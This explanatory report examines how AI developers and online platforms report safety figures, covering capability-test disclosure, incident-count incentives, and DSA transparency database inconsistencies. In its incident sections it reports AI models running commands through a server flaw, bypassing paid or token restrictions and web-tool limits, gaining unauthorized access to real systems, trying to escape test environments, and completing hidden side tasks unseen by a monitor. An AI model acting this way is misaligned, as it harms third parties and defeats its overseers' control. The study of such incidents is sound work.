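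Sixteen of the 23 items were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but the best-documented test met only 11 of 20 applicable items for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. This suggests that companies could have published much of the missing information, because a competitor had already published the same kind of detail.

Google gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no human scores to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic did give human scores, though without labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is slightly biased in Gemini's favour, because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did.

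No report met the other seven items. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Without that statement, an outsider can't tell whether any result would have changed a verdict of "threshold not crossed".

The study covers only three reports from a few months of 2025, and its scores involve judgment. STREAM also came out after the reports, so the companies couldn't have followed it. Some practices have improved since then. OpenAI's Astra card gives the number of questions, the expert baseline and the pass mark for each of the four High tests. But the card is still vague about elicitation in the biological tests, where OpenAI writes mainly that it tried various methods "where relevant".

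The frameworks don't fill this gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. This lets OpenAI replace outdated tests quickly, as it did with some of the Critical tests for Astra, but it also means that the tests for "High" can change while the label stays the same.

### Were these verdicts meant to be compared?

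Companies can reasonably argue that their thresholds exist to guide their own decisions. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases a model it rates High, and even during development for one it rates Critical. For this purpose, a threshold only has to trigger the right protections in time, and doesn't have to show whether OpenAI's model is more dangerous than Google's.

But the companies' own policies depend on such comparisons. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker protections. If so, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic promises to analyse how its models compare with competitors' if it relies on a similar argument. It also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon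 have one. If the companies' findings aren't comparable, these decisions rest on weak evidence.

Companies have better reasons to withhold some details than others. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its risk reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets and privacy, and to keep dangerous information from the public. Publishing a full set of test questions could help an attacker, and could ruin the test if the questions ended up in a later model's training data. Detailed elicitation methods could be commercially valuable or show people how to draw more capability out of a model.

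Reed and colleagues suggest ways around both problems. A company can publish one example question with the sensitive parts removed and show its full elicitation methods to an independent party that confirms they were sound.

A company can publish much of what a reader needs for a comparison without helping anyone build a weapon. This includes how many tries the model had, whether it had web access, which version of the model the company tested, and how many answers were right, refused and wrong. For Astra's tacit-knowledge test, the answer counts (38 right, 16 refused and 6 wrong) would let readers work out the score under whichever scoring rule another company had used.

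## Does a company that measures and discloses more look less safe?

Publishing raw counts helps readers compare models, but it also gives critics more failures to quote. A company that looks hard for problems usually finds more of them than a company that barely looks. The effect is easiest to see with incidents, meaning real cases in which a product caused or risked harm:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

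Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 300 and detects 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 90 incidents and the second reports 30. The second company looks three times safer, though it has three times as many incidents. A reader could correct for this by dividing each count by the share detected, but companies often don't know that share because they don't know what they missed.

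### Reports of child abuse material

Online platforms faced this problem long before AI developers did. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. According to the West Virginia Attorney General, who is suing Apple over its handling of such material, Meta filed more than 30.6 million reports in 2023, Google filed 1.47 million and Apple filed 267.

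Meta's count is about 115,000 times Apple's. The companies run different services, but differences in the amount of abuse are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Report* says a company may have a higher count because it makes "robust efforts" to find and remove child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that its figures don't reliably indicate how much exploitation occurs on a platform.

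Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. NCMEC (2025) announced that reports had fallen from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because it had started letting platforms bundle related incidents into one report. The NZ Herald reported that the 2024 total was 29.2 million incidents without bundling, so bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the most likely reason for the rest was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which limits what a platform can see. If so, Facebook's count fell mainly because it was detecting less.

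High counts can mislead too, because they may include false alarms or reports that nobody can use. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data, and none contained actionable information about an offender or victim. The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants* describes an allegation that TikTok consistently reported incidents unrelated to child exploitation. *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, quotes a letter in which NCMEC complains that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they file without disclosing that millions lack basic information.

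A company that reports more doesn't always look worse. People who follow this field know that detection varies, and some take a high count as a sign of diligence and a very low one as a warning.

### Facebook's fine in Germany

Years before the EU set up its database of moderation decisions, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to report twice a year on complaints about illegal content. For the second half of 2018, Twitter reported 256,462 complaints, YouTube 250,957 and Facebook about 500, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

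Facebook put its NetzDG complaint form where few people would find it, while Twitter and YouTube built theirs into the ordinary button for flagging a post. The German government called Facebook's procedure too hidden and too complicated in its evaluation of the law, published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. The office's president, Heinz-Josef Friehe, explained the decision to the German parliament in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* (2020). The main charge was that Facebook had counted only the complaints submitted through this form, a small part of those it had received. Facebook objected, and the fine was not yet final when Friehe wrote.

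In the American case, companies differ in how hard they search, while Facebook in Germany left most of the complaints it received out of its count. An AI developer could likewise report few incidents because its monitoring is weak, or because its definition of an incident excludes most of what the monitoring finds.

### Anthropic's incident reports

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world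 impact".

The publicity was harsher. Engadget's headline for Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, describes the server commands much more accurately than the link shorteners. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

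Anthropic's more serious incidents show how much the number of incidents a company reports depends on how it searches for them. In July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in each test.

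That search missed some relevant transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, the independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

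The result is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to measure precisely how good the scan is. A scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before the scan began.

The wider search raised the count from three incidents in 141,000 transcripts to four in 481 million, which lowered the rate from one in 47,000 to one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts presumably came from work in which such an incident was unlikely. A company that searches more can therefore look worse by its count and better by its rate.

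Anthropic's assessment did not cover a fifth case, which the UK AI Security Institute had found in its own testing. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Even a thorough search of a company's own records can miss what its model does elsewhere.

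Prevention can also change a company's incident count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they take effect. Anthropic's future incident counts will depend partly on whether it includes these blocked attempts.

### What does a rival's silence show?

OpenAI also disclosed in July that its models had reached real systems during testing, so Anthropic wasn't alone. But suppose that another developer has published nothing of this kind. It may have had no incidents, failed to detect them, or detected them and kept quiet. How much its silence should reassure us depends on how likely it would have been to find and publish an incident:

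P(incident, given silence) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability of an incident before we consider the company's silence, and s is the chance that the company would have found and published an incident if one had happened. Suppose p is 80%. If s is 90%, silence lowers the probability of an incident to 29%. If s is 10%, silence lowers it only to 78%, so we have learned almost nothing.

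Some economists would treat silence as bad news. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers can force good companies, and then nearly all companies, to disclose. For example, five AI developers might have models that misbehave in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tasks. Buyers know that each company has measured its rate, but not what the rate is.

If nobody publishes, buyers assume every company's rate is the average, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% therefore gain by publishing. The remaining companies average 4%, so the company at 3% gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the company at 4% also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last company's rate is 5%, even if it doesn't publish.

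VentureBeat's February 2026 comparison of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 similarly recommends that buyers allow for the gap when they score the risk of a supplier that has no data on repeated attacks. It also gives an example where this caution was justified. OpenAI published no jailbreak rate for long conversations with GPT-5.2, but VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an independent tester, found a 78.5% success rate in such conversations, compared with a baseline of 4.3%.

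### Why the argument works poorly for AI safety figures

Buyers usually don't know what an AI company has measured about safety, although the argument assumes they do. A buyer who sees no figure for repeated attacks can't tell whether the company got a bad result or never ran the test. This gives companies a reason not to run tests that might embarrass them, since they can then truthfully say they have no figure. Asking the company directly helps a buyer distinguish a test that was never run from a result the company won't disclose.

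Buyers also have to be able to tell whether a figure is good. Anthropic's browser result of 31.5% looks far worse than a competitor's score of 0.963, even though the two measure different things. If buyers can't tell whether a poor figure reflects a weak model or a hard test, a company with a safe model gains less by publishing.

Some disclosures are alarming only because other companies have published nothing similar. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed suspicious side tasks without triggering a monitor 18% of the time. VentureBeat presents this as a model evading its maker's monitor, while Anthropic uses the same figure to argue that a model with hidden goals would very probably be caught. Both readings are possible. If attempts were independent, the model would complete three such tasks in a row undetected about 0.6% of the time. OpenAI and Google did not face this dispute because neither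 had published a comparable result.

Companies must also lose little by disclosing. In the example, suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as looking 1.2 percentage points worse would. The companies at 1% and 2% still publish. The remaining three average 4%, so the company at 3% would look only one point better by publishing. It therefore stays silent, and buyers would judge it to be worse than it is.

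For AI developers, disclosure takes staff time, can draw hostile headlines and risks revealing weaknesses to attackers. Anthropic gave few details of its October cases and did not name the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Disclosure can also hurt rivals. The White House directive was addressed to AI firms in general, so a company could not avoid it by staying silent.

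Finally, the argument allows for companies that stay silent but not for companies that mislead. Facebook's German report shows that a count can be accurate for the complaints it includes and still badly mislead readers about the total. An outsider who sees only the published figure can't easily detect this.

### How selective are disclosures?

Buyers don't seem to consistently penalize developers for withholding information. If they did, we would expect most large developers to disclose most of what buyers want to know. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a yearly assessment that scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 41.

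The average was 17 points lower than a year earlier, but this doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. The researchers had added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. To tell how much companies' behaviour changed, we would need scores for the same companies on the old indicators.

The index ranks companies by how much they disclose, so IBM's first place is little evidence of how safely its models behave. The index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, where Stanford University (2025) describes the industry as opaque. A company can disclose a lot about one subject and little about another. Anthropic's system cards are among the most detailed, yet Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that it was one of six companies for which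 the researchers had to prepare a transparency report. Seven others, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether demand leads to disclosure. It examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety.

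The researchers counted safety-related keywords in each card and compared the count with the model's downloads. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

We would expect this if each developer follows its own habits and users do little to change them. But all 500 models in the study are popular, so it can't show whether popular models are better documented than obscure ones. A keyword count also measures how many safety terms a card mentions, not how good the testing was, so a card with a vague warning about several risks could score higher than one with a careful test of a single risk.

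### Selection and bad faith

These findings are evidence that what companies publish is not a representative sample of what happened or of what they could have measured. They are not evidence of bad faith, because this selection can also arise when a company has a small safety team, worries about different risks, or reuses an old template. Chae and colleagues attribute the differences to "arbitrary developer-level choices", but their data show that developers differ, not why.

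To show bad faith, we would need evidence of what a company knew. The lawsuit against Apple alleges that Apple's internal communications described the company as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn" while it failed to act. If proved in court, that would be much stronger evidence than a count of 267.

The German case is less clear. Friehe describes Facebook's narrow count as a decision by the company, which makes a counting error unlikely. But he writes that the networks' first reports were inadequate on nearly all the points the law required, and that some companies improved theirs considerably after his office intervened. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to inexperience with a new law.

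The transparency index and the keyword study can't settle whether AI developers that measure and disclose more look less safe, because both examine only what companies published. Anthropic's admission that its first search missed an incident is some evidence of good faith, since a company trying to hide its failures would have little reason to volunteer it. But the admission doesn't show how many incidents remain undiscovered, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

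## What happened when EU platforms had to report in a common format?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, requires online platforms such as social networks, shops and app stores to report their content moderation in a common format. Content moderation means removing, hiding or restricting what people post. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. Platforms have filed billions of records in this format, so their experience is a useful guide to what a shared format could do for AI safety figures.

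### Two accounts of the same decisions

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it has to give the user a statement of reasons explaining what it did and why. It must also send an anonymised copy to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. A typical record might show that a platform removed a video two days after someone posted it because it broke the platform's rules on violence, and that software found the video but a person made the decision. The record doesn't include the video.

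*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) counted 33 fields in the database's schema. Platforms always had to fill in eight, and another eleven under certain conditions. Eight were optional, and the documentation was unclear about the other six. Platforms therefore had a lot of discretion over how much to disclose.

Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for each reporting period. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the largest platforms must publish one at least every six months. These reports also cover subjects the database doesn't, such as the error rates of automated moderation and the languages moderators speak.

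The two channels can be checked against each other. If a platform reports that it removed ten million posts for breaking its own rules, the database should contain about ten million matching records. A mismatch needs explaining, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Readers of a system card rarely have a second account from the same company to check it against.

### The first 100 days

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. The platforms were Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eight filled in the mandatory fields, but many of their entries gave very little information.

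The most common category on five of the platforms was "scope of platform service", which covers age limits, language requirements, banned goods and nudity, among other things. A platform that removed a nude photo could file it there or under pornography. If one platform reports more pornography removals than another, a reader can't tell whether it removed more pornography or only labelled its removals differently.

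Optional fields could have resolved some of this ambiguity, but platforms rarely used them. None of the eight stated the language of the content, although most probably detect it already. Only four used the keywords that describe a violation more precisely. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its records, but the keyword was always "other", because YouTube had not finished matching its own categories to the database's.

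The schema itself caused some of the problems. Its content type field had values for text, images, video and several other types, but none for accounts, even though platforms often suspend an account for its general behaviour. Facebook and Instagram therefore listed the content type as "other" in more than half of their records and explained in a text box that the target was an account. The creation date field could hold either the date of a post or the date when someone opened an account, so a delay of 400 days could mean that a platform took over a year to remove a post, or that it promptly suspended a user who had joined over a year earlier.

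Even a clear term can cause errors if a company already uses it for something else. Snapchat filed a few hundred records crediting "trusted flaggers", which under the DSA are organisations that a national authority has approved to report illegal content, but no authority had approved any yet. Snapchat had its own programme with the same name and apparently confused the two.

The biggest contradictions were about automation. The table compares the database with the platforms' own transparency reports.

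| Platform | Database records | Transparency report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | No automation at all | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 93.9% of content removals automatic |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98.4% of content removals automatic |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |

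Facebook and Instagram may have read the definition of "fully automated" differently. In the database, the term means that no human took part in the "entire decision-process", but the documentation doesn't define that process. Meta, which owns both platforms, uses people to check how accurate its software is. If those checks are part of the process, none of Meta's decisions are fully automated, but if the process covers only the decision about one post, most of its removals probably are.

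X's discrepancies are much harder to excuse. X reported automating about 73% of its two million actions, yet it marked every record it sent to the database as involving no automation. It also claimed to have acted on every item on the day it was posted, which is implausible for a purely manual process. And 99.8% of its records concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, while in its report it listed violent speech and harassment as the main reasons for acting on content.

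The volumes didn't match either. X reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days, or about 38,000 a day, but filed about 4,700 records a day with the database. The two periods only partly overlap, which could explain some difference but not an eightfold gap.

This was an early test, and platforms had only a few months to adapt to the final schema. Trujillo and colleagues also used a version of the data that left out the longest text fields, where platforms could have added some of the missing detail. Both would be good reasons to expect better records later.

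### Little change after a year

The records didn't improve much. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion records that the same eight platforms filed from March to October 2024. The average share in the vague "scope of platform service" category fell only from 42.68% in the first 100 days to 41.04% in the last 100 days of the new period. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. Four platforms left every optional field empty. X still reported almost no automation and no delays.

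Some records contained impossible dates. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records with moderation dates earlier than the posting dates. These were only about 0.1% of its records that day, but a basic date check would have caught them.

The study also shows why precise labels matter. Shahi and colleagues examined whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections in June 2024. In September, LinkedIn removed a wave of comments from mid-July that it had labelled as election-related misinformation, so the researchers could connect them to the elections. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts in May but gave only generic reasons, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

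The account terminations in Instagram's transparency reports and in the database didn't steadily converge either. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram's third report gave 18.0 million, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. For the fourth report the gap was reversed, with 18.5 million in the report and 23.7 million in the database. Failing to file some records would only lower the database figure, so Instagram must also have counted or classified terminations differently.

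Sekwenz and colleagues found another problem in Instagram's first report. The report gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The other 94% were "other violations" that Instagram didn't break down. In the second report, a new spam category accounted for 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals. Much of the unexplained total in the first report was therefore probably spam, but readers couldn't have known that at the time.

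### A common template for the reports

Until 2025, the database had a fixed schema, but platforms chose their own layouts, categories and reporting periods for their transparency reports. TikTok's first report covered one month, while Meta's covered more than five.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced this with a mandatory template from July 1, 2025. The largest platforms now report on the same six-month periods and publish within two months, in machine-readable files. They must keep every version online for at least five years and clearly mark corrected versions. The Commission also updated the database to use the same categories, according to the European Commission's *Implementing regulation laying down templates concerning transparency reporting obligations*.

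The regulation gives precise rules for some counts. If two people report the same video, the platform counts two notices. If one notice lists ten posts, the platform counts one notice and ten items. An action is on the platform's "own initiative" if no order from a national authority or formal notice of illegal content came before it. A moderator who speaks three languages counts once for each language but only once in the total. AI developers have much less guidance for counting attacks or conversations.

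*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci), published in May 2026, was the first study of the new reports. It compared the reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630.27 million records that the eight platforms sent to the database in that period. The table gives the number of actions in each. The own-initiative columns cover violations of a platform's terms and conditions, which make up most moderation.

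| Platform | Own initiative, database | Own initiative, report | After notices, database | After notices, report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87M | 171.81M | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09M | 55.92M | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| Pinterest | 168.57M | 184.34M | 335 | 1,362 |
| TikTok | 169.18M | 258.69M | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15M | 4.01M | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 0.69M | 19.79M | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
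| X | None | 20.87M | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17M | 29.95M | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98M | 48.25M | Not separate | Not separate |

The report and the database agree to within 10% on own-initiative actions for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's ads. For YouTube's user content, the report has about 176 times as many of these actions as the database. YouTube can clearly make the two match, since its figures for ads differ by only 1.5%. It probably reports on ads and user content through separate systems, and only one seems to send its data to the database properly.

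Gaps like this may be partly legitimate. The DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam, so a platform could count spam removals in its report without filing a record for each. This could account for a lot of YouTube's gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

Snapchat's database records include almost 600 times as many actions after notices as its report does, but far fewer own-initiative actions. Snapchat may treat ordinary user complaints as formal notices in the database but not in its report. That would explain the extra actions after notices, but it would reclassify only about 1.75 million actions. The report would still have over 17 million own-initiative actions with no matching database record.

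Late filing also explains little of the gap between the reports and the database. TikTok took a median of 17.6 days to send a record, about a tenth of the six-month period, but its report has 53% more own-initiative actions than the database. Delays at the start and end of the period should also partly cancel out.

### X's two scores

Trujillo and colleagues also scored each platform's reporting quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They assessed both the database and the reports for consistency and completeness, as well as the database for timeliness and the reports for formatting. They gave completeness the most weight because an analyst can fix bad formatting but can't recover missing information.

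X scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, for its database records and 4.67 for its transparency report, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest. The report was detailed and mostly coherent, but nearly all the database records described synthetic media, which X claimed to have moderated by hand on the day it was posted. X also filed almost no records for the first 56 days of the period, and then took a median of about 31 days to send each one.

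The researchers suspect that independent teams at X handle the two channels. If so, the company has much of the information that its database records lack. The scores involve some judgment, but different weights couldn't raise X's database score, because X got the minimum on all three criteria.

X looks like one of the most transparent platforms in its report and by far the least transparent in the database, so a buyer who checked only one of them could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Neither score measures how well X moderates content.

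### More users than people

The template also requires the largest platforms to give their average monthly users in each EU country. YouTube reported 47 million in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

The DSA's definition of a user includes businesses, and tourists may use the service too. The 2026 study generously added 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million monthly tourists to the population, but YouTube's figure was still 65% higher than the total. The figure also exceeded the limit in Google's own report, where Google says user numbers shouldn't generally be higher than the population plus active enterprises.

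Google, which owns YouTube, complains that the Commission gives too little guidance on how to count users. It also suggests that privacy protections prevent it from recognising one person on several devices. This second argument is reasonable in general, because the DSA tells platforms to count each person once but doesn't require them to track people. It is less convincing for YouTube, whose figures cover signed-in users.

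An error in a platform's user count makes any rate based on it wrong too. YouTube filed about 0.11 records per user and Pinterest about 2.0. If YouTube counted many people twice, its true rate would be higher and the gap smaller. AI developers who report incidents per user or per conversation would have the same problem.

### How a tool can be 98.9% accurate and miss almost everything

The most misleading figures in the new reports may be those for automated moderation. Before the template, platforms chose their own measures. Instagram published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok published an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. The template requires all platforms to give the same three rates:

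- Accuracy: the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly.
- Precision: the share of flagged items that really are violations.
- Recall: the share of all violations that the tool flags.

For user content, YouTube's accuracy was 0.989, its precision 0.864 and its recall only 0.0015. These figures can all be true at once. A tool would get similar figures if it checked 925,000 items, of which 10,000 were violations, and caught 15 of the violations while wrongly flagging 2 acceptable items.

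| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 15 | 9,985 |
| Acceptable items | 2 | 914,998 |

The rates are then:

accuracy = (15 + 914,998) / 925,000 = 98.9%

precision = 15 / 17 = 88%

recall = 15 / 10,000 = 0.15%

The tool misses 9,985 of the 10,000 violations but is still 98.9% accurate, because almost all items are acceptable and it flags almost none of them. When violations are this rare, accuracy mostly reflects their rarity. A tool that never flagged anything would classify 915,000 items correctly, only 13 fewer, and its accuracy would also round to 98.9%.

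The same applies to the classifiers that AI developers put around their models. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a classifier that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate. Readers need the recall to know what share of dangerous requests gets through, and the number of wrongly blocked requests to know how much the classifier hinders other users.

Recall depends on how a company finds the violations that its tools missed, so YouTube's figure doesn't prove that its moderation tools are useless. One company might estimate the total number of violations on its site, including those nobody noticed, while another counts only those that its reviewers found. The first will report much lower recall even if the tools are equally good. The regulation lets platforms choose their method as long as they describe it. It requires recall "for automatically removed content", although recall depends on the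 violations that a tool did not remove.

We can estimate how different these choices were. A tool's errors are the violations it misses plus the acceptable items it flags. If all three rates come from the same set of items, the share of violations in that set must be:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the next table applies this formula to the published rates.

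| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.80% | 97.60% | 93.80% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84.00% | 94.00% | 95.00% | Impossible |

TikTok seems to have tested its tools on a set that was almost entirely violations, and YouTube on one that was almost entirely acceptable content. TikTok's accuracy is seven points lower than YouTube's, but this doesn't show which company has the better tools. If TikTok's tools kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on a set with 1% violations, their accuracy would depend almost entirely on how often they wrongly flagged acceptable items, which made up only about 4% of TikTok's test.

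Snapchat's three rates can't come from one set of items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 88%, even allowing for rounding, and it reported a lower figure. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several tools, or used different items for different rates. YouTube's figures are also rough, because it gave ranges where the template requires single values. The estimates in the table are therefore only as reliable as the assumption behind them, but the differences are too large for rounding to explain.

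The template also requires these rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported the rates by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language in a multilingual country like Belgium, but companies can't fill in a template with data they never collected.

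### What the schema fixed

The new template made the reports look alike, but each company still decided much of what went into them. The template had a column for fully automated decisions, but platforms disagreed about when a person had taken part in a decision. Platforms also had to report recall, but they chose the items on which to measure it. The 2026 study found that most formatting instructions were clear, though platforms often failed to follow them. The deeper differences came from how companies understood their obligations.

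Clear definitions help, but they aren't enough to make counts match. The regulation defines own-initiative actions fairly precisely, yet YouTube's two counts differ by a factor of 176. A company also has to apply the definition in the systems that record its decisions, and do so consistently across both reporting channels.

Some differences would remain even if every platform filled in the forms perfectly. In the sample Kaushal and colleagues studied, platforms based 99.8% of their decisions on their own terms of service and only 0.2% on the law. Two platforms can therefore report the same category under different rules, and a platform that bans more will remove more. OpenAI's safe completion rate likewise depends on the company's own rules.

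The schema still gave outsiders much more to study. Before the database existed, they had only periodic totals and almost no information about individual decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, used 439 million records to show that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole European Economic Area (the EU and some close neighbours), not in single countries, and that automated decisions were faster. They criticise the missing language data and inconsistent reporting, but conclude that the database allows a kind of scrutiny that was not possible before.

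The largest improvement is that a computer can now find many of the errors. In 2023, researchers had to extract figures from transparency reports by hand, and differences in format and detail made some comparisons impossible. With the new files, a program can check whether subtotals add up, whether the number of users exceeds the population, and whether the reports match the database. It can also catch small mistakes, such as TikTok using the country code for Ireland instead of the language code for Irish, or X reporting slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

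When outsiders can find an inconsistency, they can ask the company to explain it. Nobody could have calculated a factor of 176 for YouTube if it had published only a description of its efforts, so some of the bad results in the 2026 study are a sign that the format works.

But these checks came only after publication. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software test every report against the template before a platform can publish it. Such a test would catch wrong codes and missing numbers, as when YouTube gave a link to a PDF instead of its user figures. It wouldn't catch a plausible number that measures the wrong thing, so they also ask for clearer definitions and a controlled way to report data that doesn't fit the template. The platforms published their second round of harmonised reports in August 2026, so anyone can now repeat the comparison and see whether the gaps have narrowed.

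### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Platforms and AI developers report different kinds of facts. A platform counts events that happened once. Outsiders can't have the same 30 million items posted again to see how many YouTube would remove, and the database doesn't show them the items YouTube removed. They can check whether YouTube's two figures agree, but they can't easily check whether either is true.

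Many AI tests can be run again, which is a major advantage over content moderation. If two companies publish different attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a third party with access to the model can run the same attacks with the same number of attempts, rather than try to work out from the published figures which company was right. A reporting format for AI tests should therefore record what another tester needs to repeat them.

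The advantage is limited because companies update or withdraw their models, keep some test questions secret, and rarely give outsiders a version without safeguards. Some figures can't be reproduced at all. When Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in internal use, it counts past events in its own records, as a platform does. The lessons from the DSA apply most directly to these figures and to incident reports.

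In another respect, AI developers have a harder task than platforms. Platforms couldn't count post removals consistently, even though removing a post is fairly simple. Measuring an attack success rate involves many more choices, so two companies can fill in the same field differently in more ways.

The DSA obliges platforms to use both channels, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the law. No law requires AI developers to file each test result in a public database. The closest thing to a cross-check is a model that appears in two companies' cards, as Sol does in OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

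## What would a shared reporting schema have to contain?

A schema for AI tests has to include enough information for another tester to repeat a test and for a reader to see whether two results measure the same thing. Researchers have already built shared formats for public benchmarks, which are tests that anyone can run. Their data show which details are usually missing, and so are a good guide to what a format for safety figures would need.

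### What public test results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They also reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run AI tests or use the results. They used this research to build a 28-field schema and a public website that shows which fields are empty.

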